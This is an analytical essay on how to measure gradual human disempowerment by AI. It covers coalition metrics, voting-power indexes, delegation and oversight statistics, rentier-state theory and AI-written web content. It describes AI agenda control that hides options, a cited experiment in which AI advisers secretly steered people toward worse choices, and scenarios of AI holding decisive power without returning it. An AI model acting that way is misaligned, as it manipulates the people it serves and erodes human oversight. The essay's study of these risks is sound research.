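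Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. The table illustrates *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems join the groups that make decisions. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes.

In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten, with three members each, to three, with two members each. All of them are still entirely human, so looking only at their composition would not reveal the change.

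The remaining pathway is *agenda control*, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded.

The model also has an end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, which is a familiar structure in social choice theory. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for ranking three or more options must make one person a dictator if it meets a few reasonable-sounding conditions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how Peter Fishburn, and later Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, connected such results to the structure of decisive coalitions. According to *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*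 (2026), the decisive coalitions still form what mathematicians call a *filter* when theorists relax Arrow's demand that the group's choices be fully rational.

In a filter, a decisive coalition stays decisive when more members join it, and the overlap between any two decisive coalitions is also decisive. In a finite group, taking overlaps repeatedly leaves a single smallest decisive coalition. Its members form an oligarchy, meaning that they can settle anything together and each of them can block the others. The five-person committee's decisive coalitions don't form a filter. If Ann, Bob and Cara form one decisive coalition and Cara, Dev and Eve form another, the overlap is Cara, who can't decide anything alone.

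An oligarchy isn't necessarily bad for human influence. A jury that must be unanimous to convict or acquit has exactly one minimal decisive coalition, which is all twelve jurors. A shopkeeper who runs a business alone is also a single minimal coalition. But five AI systems that decide by majority have ten minimal coalitions, so they look as far from the end state as the original human committee. The end state is therefore a useful warning only if we also know who or what is in the coalition.

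The coalition structure doesn't show that the end state is permanent either. Boudreaux expects it to last for reasons outside the model: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

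The metrics may be difficult to apply. A committee votes under written rules, but most decisions in companies and ministries emerge from drafts, meetings and habits. Analysts would have to judge which groups could have settled each decision, and they might disagree.

### Agenda control and the older voting-power indexes

Suppose the committee still has five human members who vote as before, but an AI system now reads every proposal and forwards only those it selects for discussion. Counting coalitions among the voters still gives ten, each made up of three humans, so all three of RAND's metrics stay the same. The farming trial is a starker case because each analyst signed the recommendation alone and so counts as a decisive coalition of one.

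One possible fix is to treat the AI system as a sixth member with a veto, because no proposal can pass without its approval. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the AI system and three people, so none is all human. The same committee scores ten out of ten or zero out of ten, depending on whether the analyst counts the shortlist as part of the decision.

Political scientists and mathematicians developed a more graded approach long before modern AI. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 independently proposed measuring a member's power by how often that member's vote changes the result, assuming that everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no. On the five-person committee, the other four members can vote in 16 ways. Ann's vote matters only when exactly two of them vote yes, which happens in 6 of the 16, so her power is

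6 / 16 = 0.375

This is also Dahl's subtraction. A proposal passes with probability 11/16 if Ann votes yes and 5/16 if she votes no, a difference of 6/16.

With the AI veto, the other four people and the AI can vote in 32 ways, and Ann's vote matters in only 6 of them. Her power drops to 6/32, or about 0.19. Each of the five people still has a vote, but with half as much power as before. The AI's power is 0.5, because its approval matters whenever at least three people vote yes.

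Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. In their index, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the one whose arrival makes the coalition decisive gets the credit. A member's power is the proportion of orders in which that member gets the credit. By this measure, the AI system has half of the power and each person has a tenth. The Penrose–Banzhaf figures, rescaled to add up to 1, give the AI system only about 35%. The veto matters a great deal under both indexes, but how much depends on which one is used.

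These indexes can show that some members' votes have no effect on the outcome. In the mid-1960s, the six members of the board of Nassau County, New York, held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it, so the other three could never change the result, even though one of them had 21 votes.

They can also account for AI systems that vote alike. If two of the five committee members are copies of the same AI model and always agree, each person's Penrose–Banzhaf power falls from 0.375 to 0.25. If three members are copies, it falls to zero. RAND's counts in the table would be the same whether the AI members were identical or independent. The researchers who ran the farming trial also warn that many teams relying on one model could create a false consensus, IT之家 reports.

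Neither index helps much in measuring persuasion. If an AI adviser convinces Ann to vote differently, her power is still 0.375, because the formula depends on the voting rule and not on her reasons for voting. Measuring persuasion takes something like the farming trial, in which researchers varied the advice and checked whether the decisions changed.

### What is already counted

Financial markets have some of the best records of delegated decisions. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of orders, such as their timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision and, separately, the one responsible for carrying out the trade. For example, a pension fund manager may decide to sell a million shares and let a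 program spread the sale over the day. The separate records can distinguish this from a sale in which a program also chose what to sell, which can't be done using only the overall percentage of trading that is algorithmic.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission noted that high-frequency trading, a very fast kind of algorithmic trading, was typically estimated at half of share trading volume or more. Machines have therefore handled a large part of one important activity for many years, often with fairly simple programs. Delegating so many decisions may be a sign of disempowerment, but the share of trades alone isn't enough to show whether it is.

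Government registers count systems rather than decisions. The United Kingdom requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The Netherlands runs a national algorithm register, and US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024. A tool that sorts mail and a tool that screens a million benefit claims each add one entry. The registers also leave out some of the most sensitive uses, especially in defense and intelligence. They are more useful for finding systems worth investigating than for measuring how much governments delegate.

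Some AI companies publish data on how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into *augmentation*, in which people collaborate with it, and *automation*, in which they delegate to it. Anthropic's examples of augmentation are learning, working through several versions of a task and getting feedback. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its consumer site as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. PPC Land reports that augmentation had risen to 53% by February 2026.

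These figures are weak evidence that people are keeping control. Anthropic says changes to the product may have contributed to the shift in November. In the January 2026 report, automation remains dominant among businesses that build Claude into their own software, and a later drop there reflected a change in how workflows were classified, according to PPC Land. The index also covers only one company's models. Finally, people can collaborate with an AI and still have little influence over the result. The analysts in the farming trial worked back and forth with an agent, which would probably count as augmentation, yet the agent settled most of the choices that the researchers studied.

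In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of the company's research and development AI has taken over. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90%.

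According to IT之家, the estimate starts from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from internal records and messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. No kind of task was rated completely autonomous.

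The jump is too large to dismiss as noise, but Claude rated its own role, and errors in those ratings could affect the level. The percentage also measures who does the work. Researchers who pick all the projects and hand them to Claude would get the same score as researchers who let Claude suggest projects, though the first group has much more influence over where the research goes.

Outsiders have little to check such figures against. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes additional measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. It also recommends tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

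Data on the wider economy are even scarcer. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human overrides don't yet exist. They instead use AI investment, the number of industrial robots and the electricity use of data centres, and acknowledge that these don't directly measure delegation.

Purchases by AI agents would be especially useful to count, since buying is one of the main ways people influence the economy. No official statistic appears to cover them. Payment records show who paid whom, but not whether the buyer chose a particular pair of running shoes or told an agent to find a good pair. A useful statistic would separate purchases in which the buyer named the product from those in which the agent chose it, because a combined total would be hard to interpret.

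In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of more than 20 companies in four industry groups. Workers there spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. The study found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. A move into supervision could give workers more control or less, depending on whether they can change what the systems do.

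### The same count can mean more influence or less

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, raises an objection that applies to all of these counts. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost any power that matters, and they may be able to build things they never could before. Similarly, Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that he feels his own agency has grown because AI lets him make apps and simulations.

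The essay contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. A reader of the essay adds the example of a piano, which lets people compose music they could hardly work out with their voices alone. Having more options doesn't guarantee more influence, as in the essay's example of an AI system that gives someone a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons.

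*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. On this view, a rising share of delegated decisions might be good news. This seems right, since a patient who hands a difficult diagnosis to a better doctor gets more of what they want. But the argument depends on knowing that the AI systems pursue what people want, and on people being able to respond if the systems stop doing so.

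*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a more useful test than the number of decisions handed to AI. It argues that meaningful agency depends on whether people can in practice shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and doesn't require them to supervise every action. A hospital could let AI schedule every operation and still pass if its doctors set the priorities, patients could appeal, and managers could go back to the old system within a week. Another hospital with the same share of AI decisions could fail on all three.

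Some evidence also suggests that heavy delegation can weaken people's ability to challenge what AI produces. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI tool for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the results. The study is small and didn't randomly assign how much people delegated, but it gives a reason to measure both how much work people hand over and whether they can still judge it.

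### Testing whether people still have a say

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose an AI system recommends whether to grant 1,000 loans and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who overrides exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, and so does a reviewer who has stopped reading and overrides 20 at random, which on average corrects fewer than one mistake.

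The rate can also fall because a system that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Some published figures count interventions by software rather than by people. For example, IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August. A separate check flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and around 50 of these go to a person.

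Review time is easier to interpret, at least when it is very short. A reviewer with 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If a careful check takes ten minutes, most of the checks can't be careful. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, find that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

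Companies have a strong incentive to shorten these checks. At Anthropic, waiting for a person causes 80% of the delays in Claude's work sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a 2026 paper, as described by EconoTimes, that repeated requests for approval may lead people to pay less attention.

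A direct way to detect rubber-stamping is to insert errors that a reviewer ought to catch. Airports test security screeners this way by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In the loan example, a manager could add 50 obviously bad recommendations. The careful reviewer would catch nearly all of them, and the reviewer who overrides at random would catch about one.

Seeded errors have limits, as another reader of *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. Testers tend to insert the kinds of mistakes they already expect. An institution may also fail to act on an error its staff spotted, because it fears legal liability or responds too slowly. The test also needs a right answer, which many important decisions, such as whether to raise a tax or close a school, don't have.

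For those decisions, the method of the farming trial seems more promising. An institution could randomly vary which of two options its AI system favors and see how often the staff choose the favored one. If they nearly always did, they would be adding little judgment. This would measure influence much more directly than an override rate does. The drawback is that the institution would be deliberately steering its own staff, so it would have to limit the test to cases where it would accept either option.

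Predictability is another possible measure. One could ask managers to forecast how their AI system will handle 100 cases, then compare the forecasts with what it does. If the forecasts are poor, the managers probably can't set the system's instructions with much confidence. Good forecasts are weaker evidence that managers have control, since people can predict a system they have no power to change.

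Interviews can reveal changes that usage data miss. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies, in which people described few layoffs but less hiring. They also said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. An interviewer can ask who planned the reorganisation and whether anyone could have refused, which counts of conversations would not show. But all 58 companies use Claude, so companies that tried AI and gave it up are probably missing from the sample.

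People are also unreliable at reporting what influences them. The experts in the farming trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which AI advisers secretly steered people towards worse options in financial and emotional decisions. The advisers shifted preferences by as much as 38 percentage points, but at least three-quarters of the participants still called them helpful. People's reports that they feel in control are therefore only weak evidence that they are, though reports of feeling powerless are still worth taking seriously.

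Boudreaux tries to protect his judgment by writing down his ideas before he asks an AI model anything. The farming trial suggests this may not be enough. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls *agency audits*, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that go beyond counting coalition members and test whether AI systems influence outcomes or shape which options reach people. They also suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

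A minimum like that would be easy to meet on paper. A ministry could put a person in every decisive coalition, give each one 90 seconds per case and accept whatever they sign. An audit that planted errors and randomly varied the advice would be much harder to satisfy. The audit would also have to take place inside the institution, because the same model could be an adviser people often ignore in one ministry and the effective decision-maker in another.

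## How is a state's dependence on its citizens measured?

A state depends on its citizens to the extent that it needs their taxes, work, military service and cooperation to function. Kulveit and colleagues think states have stayed responsive because they would be in trouble if the public stopped cooperating. An audit inside a ministry can test whether its staff still shape its decisions, but it can't measure this dependence. Although no standard figure covers all of it, governments and international bodies already collect data on each part.

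### What a state needs from its people

For taxes, researchers can use the Government Revenue Dataset, which covers most of the world's countries. McNabb's *Updated Government Revenue Dataset provides new insights into developing country tax collection* introduces one of its updates. The dataset records government revenue from oil and mining separately from other revenue. If AI replaced workers, revenue would shift from wages towards company profits, but the dataset has no category for AI companies.

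The World Bank publishes the size of each country's armed forces as a share of its labor force, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime collects police numbers. AI could let a government patrol, watch and fight with fewer people. For administrative work, the World Bank's Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators record public employment and pay in about 200 countries. Kulveit and colleagues think officials matter partly because they apply rules with some discretion. If governments can control AI systems, those systems would not build rival power bases or object on principle.

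Payroll figures could easily overstate how much a state depends on its citizens' work. In Kuwait, most employed citizens work for the government, largely because public jobs are a way of sharing out oil money, and the government hardly needs all that work done. A ministry could likewise keep its clerks for years after AI had taken over their duties, and the employment figures would look the same.

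Compliance is the hardest part to observe. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that states rely on people paying taxes more or less willingly, because forcing everyone would cost too much. Surveys ask people whether cheating on taxes is ever justified, and some tax authorities estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of wages from which employers withhold tax, but 55% of income that nobody else reports to the agency. This difference probably has more to do with how visible the income is than with loyalty to the state. If AI made all income as visible as wages, compliance would rise even if people had become much less willing to pay.

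These series all count what people supply today, but dependence is about what would happen if they stopped. Two governments might each get half their revenue from taxes on wages. If one had ten years' revenue saved in an investment fund, it could ignore a tax strike that would bankrupt the other.

### Why taxing people might give them a say

A common account is that parliaments gained power because kings needed money. Taxpayers in early modern England and France could hide their wealth, move it or produce less, so a ruler could often raise more by offering them representation and some say over how the money was spent.

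Rentier-state theory is about what happens when a ruler doesn't depend on citizens for revenue. In economics, *rent* is income beyond what it costs to supply something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. Hussein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for states that receive substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi added in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani, that the rents go directly to the government and that only a few people help to generate them, while the majority only spend or distribute them.

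In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) sets out several ways oil income could protect a government from its people. Low taxes give people less reason to demand a say. Spending on patronage buys support, and a large state can crowd out business groups and associations that might have organised against it. Oil money can also pay for more repression. Oil-based growth may not create the educated, specialised workforce whose skills give it bargaining power.

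Not all historians of the Middle East accept the tax part of this account. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand that rulers explain how they used the money. Heavy taxes produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy.

### Does oil money block democracy?

Ross tested the theory on data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The larger a country's oil exports were as a share of its economy, the less democratic it tended to be five years later, after allowing for its earlier democracy score, income, religion and membership of the OECD group of rich countries. On a scale from 0 to 10, relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other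 farm products, which produce little rent and employ many people, did not.

States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic, as the theory predicts, but the link faded when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to take effect. A more serious weakness, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when the model compared each country only with its own past. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and someone comparing the two could mistake any of those differences for the effect of oil.

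Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether 53 countries that relied on natural resources became less democratic as their resource income rose. Only eight did. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger set of countries also found no support for a resource curse.

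Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil states with themselves over time rather than with other states. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states did so faster. After 1980, countries without much oil moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

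Andersen and Ross also argued that the older data could not be used to test the theory, because oil started to hold back democracy only when the money reached the state. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil per person in 1949, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

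This explanation fits the timing well, though Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation. The size of the effect is also uncertain. On a 100-point democracy scale, a large rise in oil income lowers a country's score over five years by about one point if the break comes in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984.

The theory is about government revenue, so a more direct test needs revenue figures. Older databases often counted taxes on oil companies as ordinary taxes. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, separated the two for 159 countries between 1990 and 2010, using an early version of the Government Revenue Dataset. In 29 of these countries, less than 60% of revenue came from ordinary taxes. Only three of the 29 (Botswana, Timor-Leste and Venezuela) averaged at least 50 out of 100 for democracy over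 the period.

Their statistical models gave similar results. The chance of a move to democracy was 4.2% where governments had very little non-tax revenue, and 1.6% where it equaled 10% of GDP. When they analyzed their data with Haber and Menaldo's type of model, non-tax revenue was still associated with less democracy in the long run.

But Prichard and colleagues found much weaker evidence that taxing people makes a state more democratic. The estimated effect was positive, negative or too uncertain to tell, depending on the method. Causation also seems to run both ways, since democracies may find it easier to raise taxes. The journal version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), describes a long-term relationship, driven mainly by oil, in which sudden changes in revenue don't quickly produce political changes.

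Oil wealth does not always hinder democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, oil money lets the rich accept democracy without fearing that voters will tax them heavily.

The evidence still supports a fairly narrow claim, that since about 1980 dictatorships with large oil revenues under state control have been less likely to become democracies. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), also reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Much less evidence supports the idea that oil revenue destroys established democracies, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on them. Yet that idea matters most for gradual disempowerment, at least in the rich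 democracies where many of the leading AI companies are based.

### A budget that adds up to the same total

Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes. Over a decade, AI replaces many workers, and the companies that provide it become very profitable.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 50 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies' profits | 5 | 35 |
| All other taxes | 45 | 45 |
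| Total | 100 | 100 |

If we treat taxes on AI companies the way Prichard and colleagues treat taxes on oil companies, ordinary taxes fall from 95% of revenue to 65%, not far above the level below which democracies were rare. Total tax revenue doesn't show this decline, because it hasn't changed and still supplies all of the government's income.

Whether it makes sense to treat them that way depends on who owns the companies. If most citizens own shares through their pensions, the extra 30 still comes out of citizens' income, and they have good reason to care how the government spends it. But they have less leverage than before, because a strike deprives the government of tax on the workers' wages, while if shareholders sell in protest, someone else buys the shares and the company pays the same tax.

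If five founders own the companies, the government has a strong reason to keep those five people happy. The old bargain between rulers and taxpayers would still hold, but it would benefit the founders. If the state itself owns the companies, some of the money may arrive as dividends, which the government can collect without anyone's consent. This case most closely resembles oil after nationalisation.

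Foreign ownership could change the total as well. If the AI companies book their profits abroad, the government in the example loses 30 from wages, gains nothing and has 70 left to spend. It might then need its remaining taxpayers more than before, even though many of them can pay less. Many countries could be in this position, since few have leading AI companies of their own.

Tax composition is therefore worth tracking only alongside figures on ownership. The share of revenue that comes from the ten largest corporate taxpayers would also be useful, and many tax authorities could calculate it from their own records.

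Recent work on public finance suggests that tax categories may stop showing how much a state depends on its citizens. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments may come to rely on taxing consumption as AI displaces labor. If AI systems later used a growing share of the economy's resources, taxing what people consume would no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. A consumption tax also largely returns the state's own money if households live mostly on government payments. A boycott by shoppers would then cost the state very little, even though the tax appears to depend on citizens.

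### From the resource curse to an intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory of the resource curse to AI. They argue that states and companies invest in people's education, health and freedom partly because they profit from what people produce. Once AI produces most of the value, that incentive disappears, as it does for a ruler with an oil field.

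Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about elites and adds that a country's military power would no longer depend on its population. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a catastrophic possibility to plan for, and acknowledges that AI might be much like earlier technology.

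A basic income is the usual answer to lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could make the political problem worse, because people would depend on payments from a state that no longer depends on them. The payments solve the economic problem only as long as the state keeps acting in people's interests.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says in an interview with Rob Wiblin that governments tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If a third of the population had no work and plenty of time, he thinks it would be too risky for the state to let them agitate as freely as people do now. People would also compete for shares of the same fund, so one group's success in arguing its case could reduce another group's share. Citizens themselves might then support free speech less.

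As Wiblin points out in the interview, the two halves of this argument are in tension, because citizens who can frighten a government into a crackdown still have some power over it. Duvenaud replies that the government's need for workers used to restrain it from cracking down, and that this restraint would be gone. That seems plausible for a government that already wants to rule without consent, but less so for one that expects to face voters in two years, unless elections had already stopped mattering. Duvenaud also accepts that people might persuade the government to pay everyone more, in which case one group's gain need not be another's loss.

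### How far does AI resemble oil?

Governments were able to seize oil because the reserves couldn't be moved abroad. An AI company, however, can train its models in one country, run them in another and book its profits in a third. Ireland shows how a state can act when it depends on taxpayers that could leave. A few foreign multinationals pay a large part of its corporation tax, and its government spent eight years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it €13 billion in tax.

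AI companies can move, which makes them more like the merchants who bargained with kings than like an oil field. But ordinary people wouldn't necessarily gain from the bargaining. Governments competing to attract the companies might even end up with less money and less freedom to act on what their voters want.

The companies also need things that only a working society provides, at least for now. Data centres take years to build and need a great deal of electricity, and their owners need courts to enforce contracts and police to keep saboteurs out. A government can tax a data centre or threaten to cut off its power. This gives the government leverage over the companies, but citizens share in it only if they still control the government by other means.

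Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It had held free elections for generations before its first major discovery in 1969. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) lists Norway and Botswana as economies that benefited from their resources. Botswana was very poor when it found its diamonds, so prior wealth can't be the whole explanation.

Norway suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it. Ross's results partly fit this. In Ross's model, a poor country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses almost a point on the ten-point democracy scale, whereas a country ten times richer loses only 0.16.

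But the Norwegian state has continued to depend on its citizens. It still taxes wages and spending heavily, and people still teach in the schools, staff the hospitals and serve in the army. Norway isn't among the 29 states in which ordinary taxes supplied less than 60% of revenue. So we can't tell from its experience whether its institutions held because they were good or because the state still depended on its people. If AI did most of the work, only the first explanation would be very reassuring.

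The same problem affects the less fortunate oil states, so the comparison with oil may understate what AI could do. Iran in the 1970s had enormous oil revenues and spent much of them on its armed forces. But strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of its exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. Oil had freed the Shah from depending on taxpayers, but not on oil workers or soldiers, whereas AI might free a government from depending on all three.

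### Would the soldiers refuse?

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why soldiers and police link a government to its people. If a government mistreats the families its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders.

The number of military personnel is an obvious indicator of a state's dependence on its citizens, but a poor one, because a large army may mean either that the state needs its people or that it needs many of them to control the rest. Ross found that countries with larger armed forces relative to their labor force tended to be less democratic, and that oil wealth was associated with higher military spending but had no clear link to the size of the armed forces. North Korea has one of the largest armies in the world for its population.

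Research on uprisings suggests that who the soldiers are matters more than how many there are. Eva Bellin, a political scientist who compared the Arab uprisings of 2011, found that armies tied to the ruler by family or sect were more willing to shoot protesters. The more professional armies of Tunisia and Egypt stood aside once the protests had grown large. Bahrain, which had recruited many of its security forces from abroad and few from its Shia majority, put down its uprising with help from its neighbours. Figures on conscription, foreign recruits and the ethnic make-up of elite units would therefore be more informative than a headcount, though governments often keep the ethnic make-up secret.

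Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of this correlation may be reverse causation, because soldiers also tend to desert a government that already looks likely to fall. A single officer's refusal rarely stops an order from being carried out. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops into Beijing against the protesters, but the army removed him and other officers took the troops in.

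The most important measure under AI would be how many people must cooperate for an order to succeed. Suppose a city has 10,000 police officers and needs 6,000 of them to clear the streets. The operation fails if more than 4,000 refuse. If drones and automated surveillance cut the number needed to 300, it fails only if more than 9,700 refuse. This change doesn't appear in staffing figures, because the city still employs 10,000 officers.

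Governments are unlikely to publish that smaller number. Outside analysts could estimate it roughly from the equipment that police forces and armies buy, how many people it takes to operate it, and whether the law requires a person to approve each use of force. These estimates would not capture a possibility raised by Kulveit and colleagues, that surveillance could become good enough to stop protests before they start. The government would then not need to order soldiers to suppress protests, so their right to refuse would no longer constrain it.

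## Can influence over culture and personal judgment be measured?

People also influence society through what they write, sing, teach and tell one another. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could displace people in this role too. They propose tracking AI's share of widely consumed content, how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. Researchers have fairly good data on AI's share of web page text, but much less on the rest.

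### How much of the web does AI write?

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the open web. They estimate that by August 2026, 23.6% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained writing that AI had produced or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year.

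Nobody can look up who really wrote a web page, so the researchers relied on detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors make two kinds of mistakes. On English pages from before 2022, when people wrote practically everything, the main detector wrongly flagged 4.5%. On a set of English texts known to come from AI, it caught 72%. A simplified version of the correction for these mistakes is

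true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 20% of pages, the true share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. If it caught only half of AI text, the true share would be 34%. The detector did worse outside English, catching only 36% of AI text in other languages and wrongly flagging 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language.

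Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, which I think greatly understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, the final estimate fell between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the model allowed. Even 9% would be a large rise from almost nothing.

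Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and main detector as Visokay and colleagues, but found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' closest figure is 32.8%, for pages entirely in English. They leave out pages with little text, strip out menus and adjust for the AI writing that detectors miss. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language pages if they stripped nothing out, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

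Pew Research Center also ran some pages through a second, commercial detector, which agreed with the first on 96% of them. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two detectors that label most pages as human-written will often agree anyway. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

The web also contains many pages that are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35%, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports a higher estimate from the marketing firm Graphite, that AI has produced about half of new online articles since January 2025. The share among new articles is more relevant to what AI is adding to culture, while the share among all pages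 is more relevant to what a reader might come across.

### What do people actually read and hear?

Kulveit and colleagues asked about *widely consumed* content, and a page that nobody opens has little influence on culture. Production and consumption can differ greatly. In November 2025 the music streaming service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the music it received each day but only around 0.5% of what people streamed, and it considered many of those streams fraudulent. The pattern seems similar for articles. According to The Star, an October 2025 analysis found that AI articles did far worse than human ones in search, and that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared there.

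The web estimates show the same pattern. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of hair salons and roofing contractors. The researchers also estimated how much time someone following links at random would spend on each group of sites. Weighting the pages by those estimates puts AI's share of what this hypothetical reader sees at very roughly 16% to 21%. Real readers often arrive through search engines and apps, so this is only a crude guide to what people read.

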